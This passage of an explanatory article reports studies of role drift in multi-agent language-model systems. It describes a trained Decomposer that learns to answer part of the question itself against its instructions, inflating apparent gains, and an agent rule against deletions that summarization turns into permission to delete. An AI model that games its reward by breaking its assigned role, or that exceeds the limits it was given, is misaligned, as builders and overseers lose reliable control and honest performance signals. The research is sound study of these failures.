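"#1" and "Nepal" are equally likely under the neutral prompt, but "#1" is eight times as likely as "Nepal" under the role prompt. If training made each word's probability the same under both prompts, the role utility of each word would be zero, and the role prompt would no longer affect the choice.

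The Decomposer's neutral prompt still begins "You are a question decomposer" but leaves out the example and the warning against giving answers. For this module, role utility therefore measures the effect of detailed instructions rather than of a job title.

#### Forgetting a role or learning to break it

Cao and colleagues also compared the two prompts before training, when the Decomposer put answers into 13% of its questions with the role prompt and 21% with the neutral prompt. If training had only made the role prompt ineffective, the rate might have settled near 21%. It reached 60% after training, so the Decomposer seems to have learned to put answers into its questions, which its instructions forbid.

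The Reader's case looks more like forgetting. The original model followed altered passages 66% of the time with the role prompt and 58% with the neutral one. Preliminary training on examples raised the rate with the role prompt to 86%, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to about the level of the neutral prompt.

The change was in the modules' weights, so it would survive a restart with an empty context. A missing prompt can't explain it, because both modules received their role prompts throughout. A long conversation can't either, because the modules answered separate questions. The change also ran against the assigned roles. The Decomposer became more like the Solver by answering part of the question itself, whereas specialists who grow into their jobs would be expected to diverge.

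#### Role Anchor and its cost

Role Anchor is a penalty that Cao and colleagues add during training to keep the role prompt's effect close to what it was before. At each position in the text, it compares the role utilities of the five most likely next words or word pieces with those in a frozen copy of the earlier model.

It first subtracts the average utility of the five from each of them. This is because adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change which words the role favours. If ū is the utility after this subtraction, the penalty is

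L = average of (ū_now − ū_before)²

and training maximizes

expected reward − λ × (sum of the modules' penalties)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the invented example, which has only two possible words, the subtraction gives 1.04 for "#1" and −1.04 for "Nepal". If the role prompt stopped having an effect, both values would become zero and the penalty would be 1.04², or about 1.08. If the role prompt still made "#1" eight times as likely relative to "Nepal" as the neutral prompt does, there would be no penalty, even if the model had improved under both prompts.

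This also means the penalty doesn't prohibit any particular behaviour. A Decomposer could become much more likely to write "Nepal" under both prompts and avoid the penalty, as long as the difference between the prompts stayed the same. Testing what the module does is therefore still necessary. The next table gives averages from three training runs, measured at a slightly different point from the 54% figure for the Reader.

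| Measure | Final-answer reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader system:** correct answers | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| Answers that follow altered passages | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Correct answers with an unrelated passage | 18.7% | 3.0% |
| **Decomposer system:** correct answers | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Sub-questions that contain an answer | 59.6% | 14.3% |

Role Anchor kept both modules close to their original roles, but it lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points in the Reader's system and 25.3 points in the Decomposer's system. A low score is desirable when the passage is unrelated, because the Reader has no evidence to answer from.

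Ordinary training raised the accuracy of the Decomposer's system by 31 points, compared with 5.7 points under Role Anchor. On average across the three runs, 86% of the apparent gain disappeared when the Decomposer had to keep to its role, though the share varied a lot between runs. Cao and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from the Decomposer doing the Solver's job.

The 86% may be too high, because the penalty could also have prevented legitimate learning. To check this, Cao and colleagues looked at the direction in which training moved the weights. The Decomposer's updates pointed partly in the direction associated with drift only when training had no penalty. But the penalized updates had almost no consistent direction from one round of training to the next. This could mean there was little left to learn without the shortcut, or that the penalty had made learning difficult.

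A weaker penalty may do less harm. In a separate set of runs, setting λ to 0.02 raised the Reader system's accuracy from 34% to 41% and its use of altered passages from 75% to 90%. The size of this benefit is uncertain because the baseline in those runs differs considerably from the one in the table.

Whether drift is worth preventing depends on what the system is for. Someone who only wants correct answers might accept a Decomposer that solves part of the problem. But a Reader that relies on memory will miss changes to its source material, and the Decomposer's shortcut defeats the purpose of giving the work to a cheaper Solver.

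These results also come from a setup quite different from ChatDev's. The models were small and several generations old, and they answered questions instead of writing software. Each trained module had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights, so the modules were no longer exact copies after training. The Decomposer and Solver were never copies of each other, since they started from models of different sizes. ChatDev's agents share weights that stay fixed while they work, so this kind of drift can't develop during a project.

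### When training fits the role

Training can also make agents better suited to their assigned jobs. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate version of Qwen3-1.7B for each of two agents that had to plan a path across a ten-by-ten grid. One agent wrote and ran code to find a path, and the other checked the result and chose the moves.

The trained pair solved 96% of the problems. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two sets of weights but left the roles in place, the pair solved 6%, about the same as a single untrained agent. Training had clearly made the two versions different in ways that mattered for their jobs. The score doesn't show whether each agent kept doing its old job after the swap or had become bad at the other one.

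The reward may explain why training supported these roles but undermined the roles in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Zhao and colleagues rewarded each agent for its own part of the work as well as for the team's success. In their coding teams, for example, a tester earned a reward if a known correct program passed its tests. But the two studies also differ in their models and tasks, so only a direct comparison could confirm this explanation.

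Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-OPD*, trained a pair closer to a software company, a Coder and a Tester that both started from the same small model. A larger model acted as their teacher. For each word that the Coder wrote, the teacher calculated how likely it would be to write the same word as a Coder and as a Tester. The difference is the role advantage:

A = log p(word | own role) − log p(word | other role)

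The formula resembles role utility, but with the colleague's role in place of the neutral prompt. Role Anchor preserves an existing difference, while this training increases the difference by favouring words with a high role advantage.

Swapping the trained Coder and Tester reduced their accuracy on programming problems. The drop was 3.8 percentage points larger when the role advantage had its normal weight in training than when it had none. Swapping the untrained pair made no difference because both agents had the same model weights.

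Separate weights aren't always better than shared ones. When Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B, separate weights scored 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points higher on three programming benchmarks but lower on two of the three mathematics benchmarks. The researchers suggest that the mathematics roles overlapped more, so each agent could learn from the other's work. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports that agents with shared weights learned slightly faster at first, before those with separate weights overtook them.

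### A role that belongs to the company

A builder could object that it doesn't matter whether any copy keeps its role. A club can have a treasurer for a century even though no one person serves that long. ChatDev similarly creates a new programmer agent for each conversation and gives it the same job description. On this view, a role lasts in the organization if the company assigns it again at every call.

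Paul's case supports this view. The agent never failed when the software sent the role prompt every turn, and restoring a missing prompt corrected its behaviour immediately. The software's developers later fixed the fault by resending the prompt every turn by default. Keeping the role in the prompt also makes agents easy to replace, since any copy can take over a job if it receives the right prompt and the current documents.

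The company can still lose a role if its software fails to send the prompt, as Paul's did, or if the prompt loses influence during a long conversation, as it did for the simulated students. ChatDev's short conversations probably offer some protection against the second problem.

A rule can also change as agents pass it on. Li and colleagues, who propose storing safety limits in signed records outside the conversation, give the example of an agent that must not delete anything outside the folder for login code. After a summary, the rule becomes an instruction to "clean up irrelevant files", which permits deletions that the original rule prohibited.

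Role violations caused by training are harder for the company to correct, because resending the prompt may not help. The Decomposer received its job description with every question and still violated it more often as training went on. A builder who checked only the prompts and the final scores would have missed this, because the prompts stayed the same and the scores improved.

Even if the company avoids all these problems, a lasting role doesn't make the copies themselves different. Suppose the company swaps the programmer's and reviewer's prompts, histories and positions. If both run on the same weights, they will switch jobs, and each will behave as the other did before, apart from random variation.
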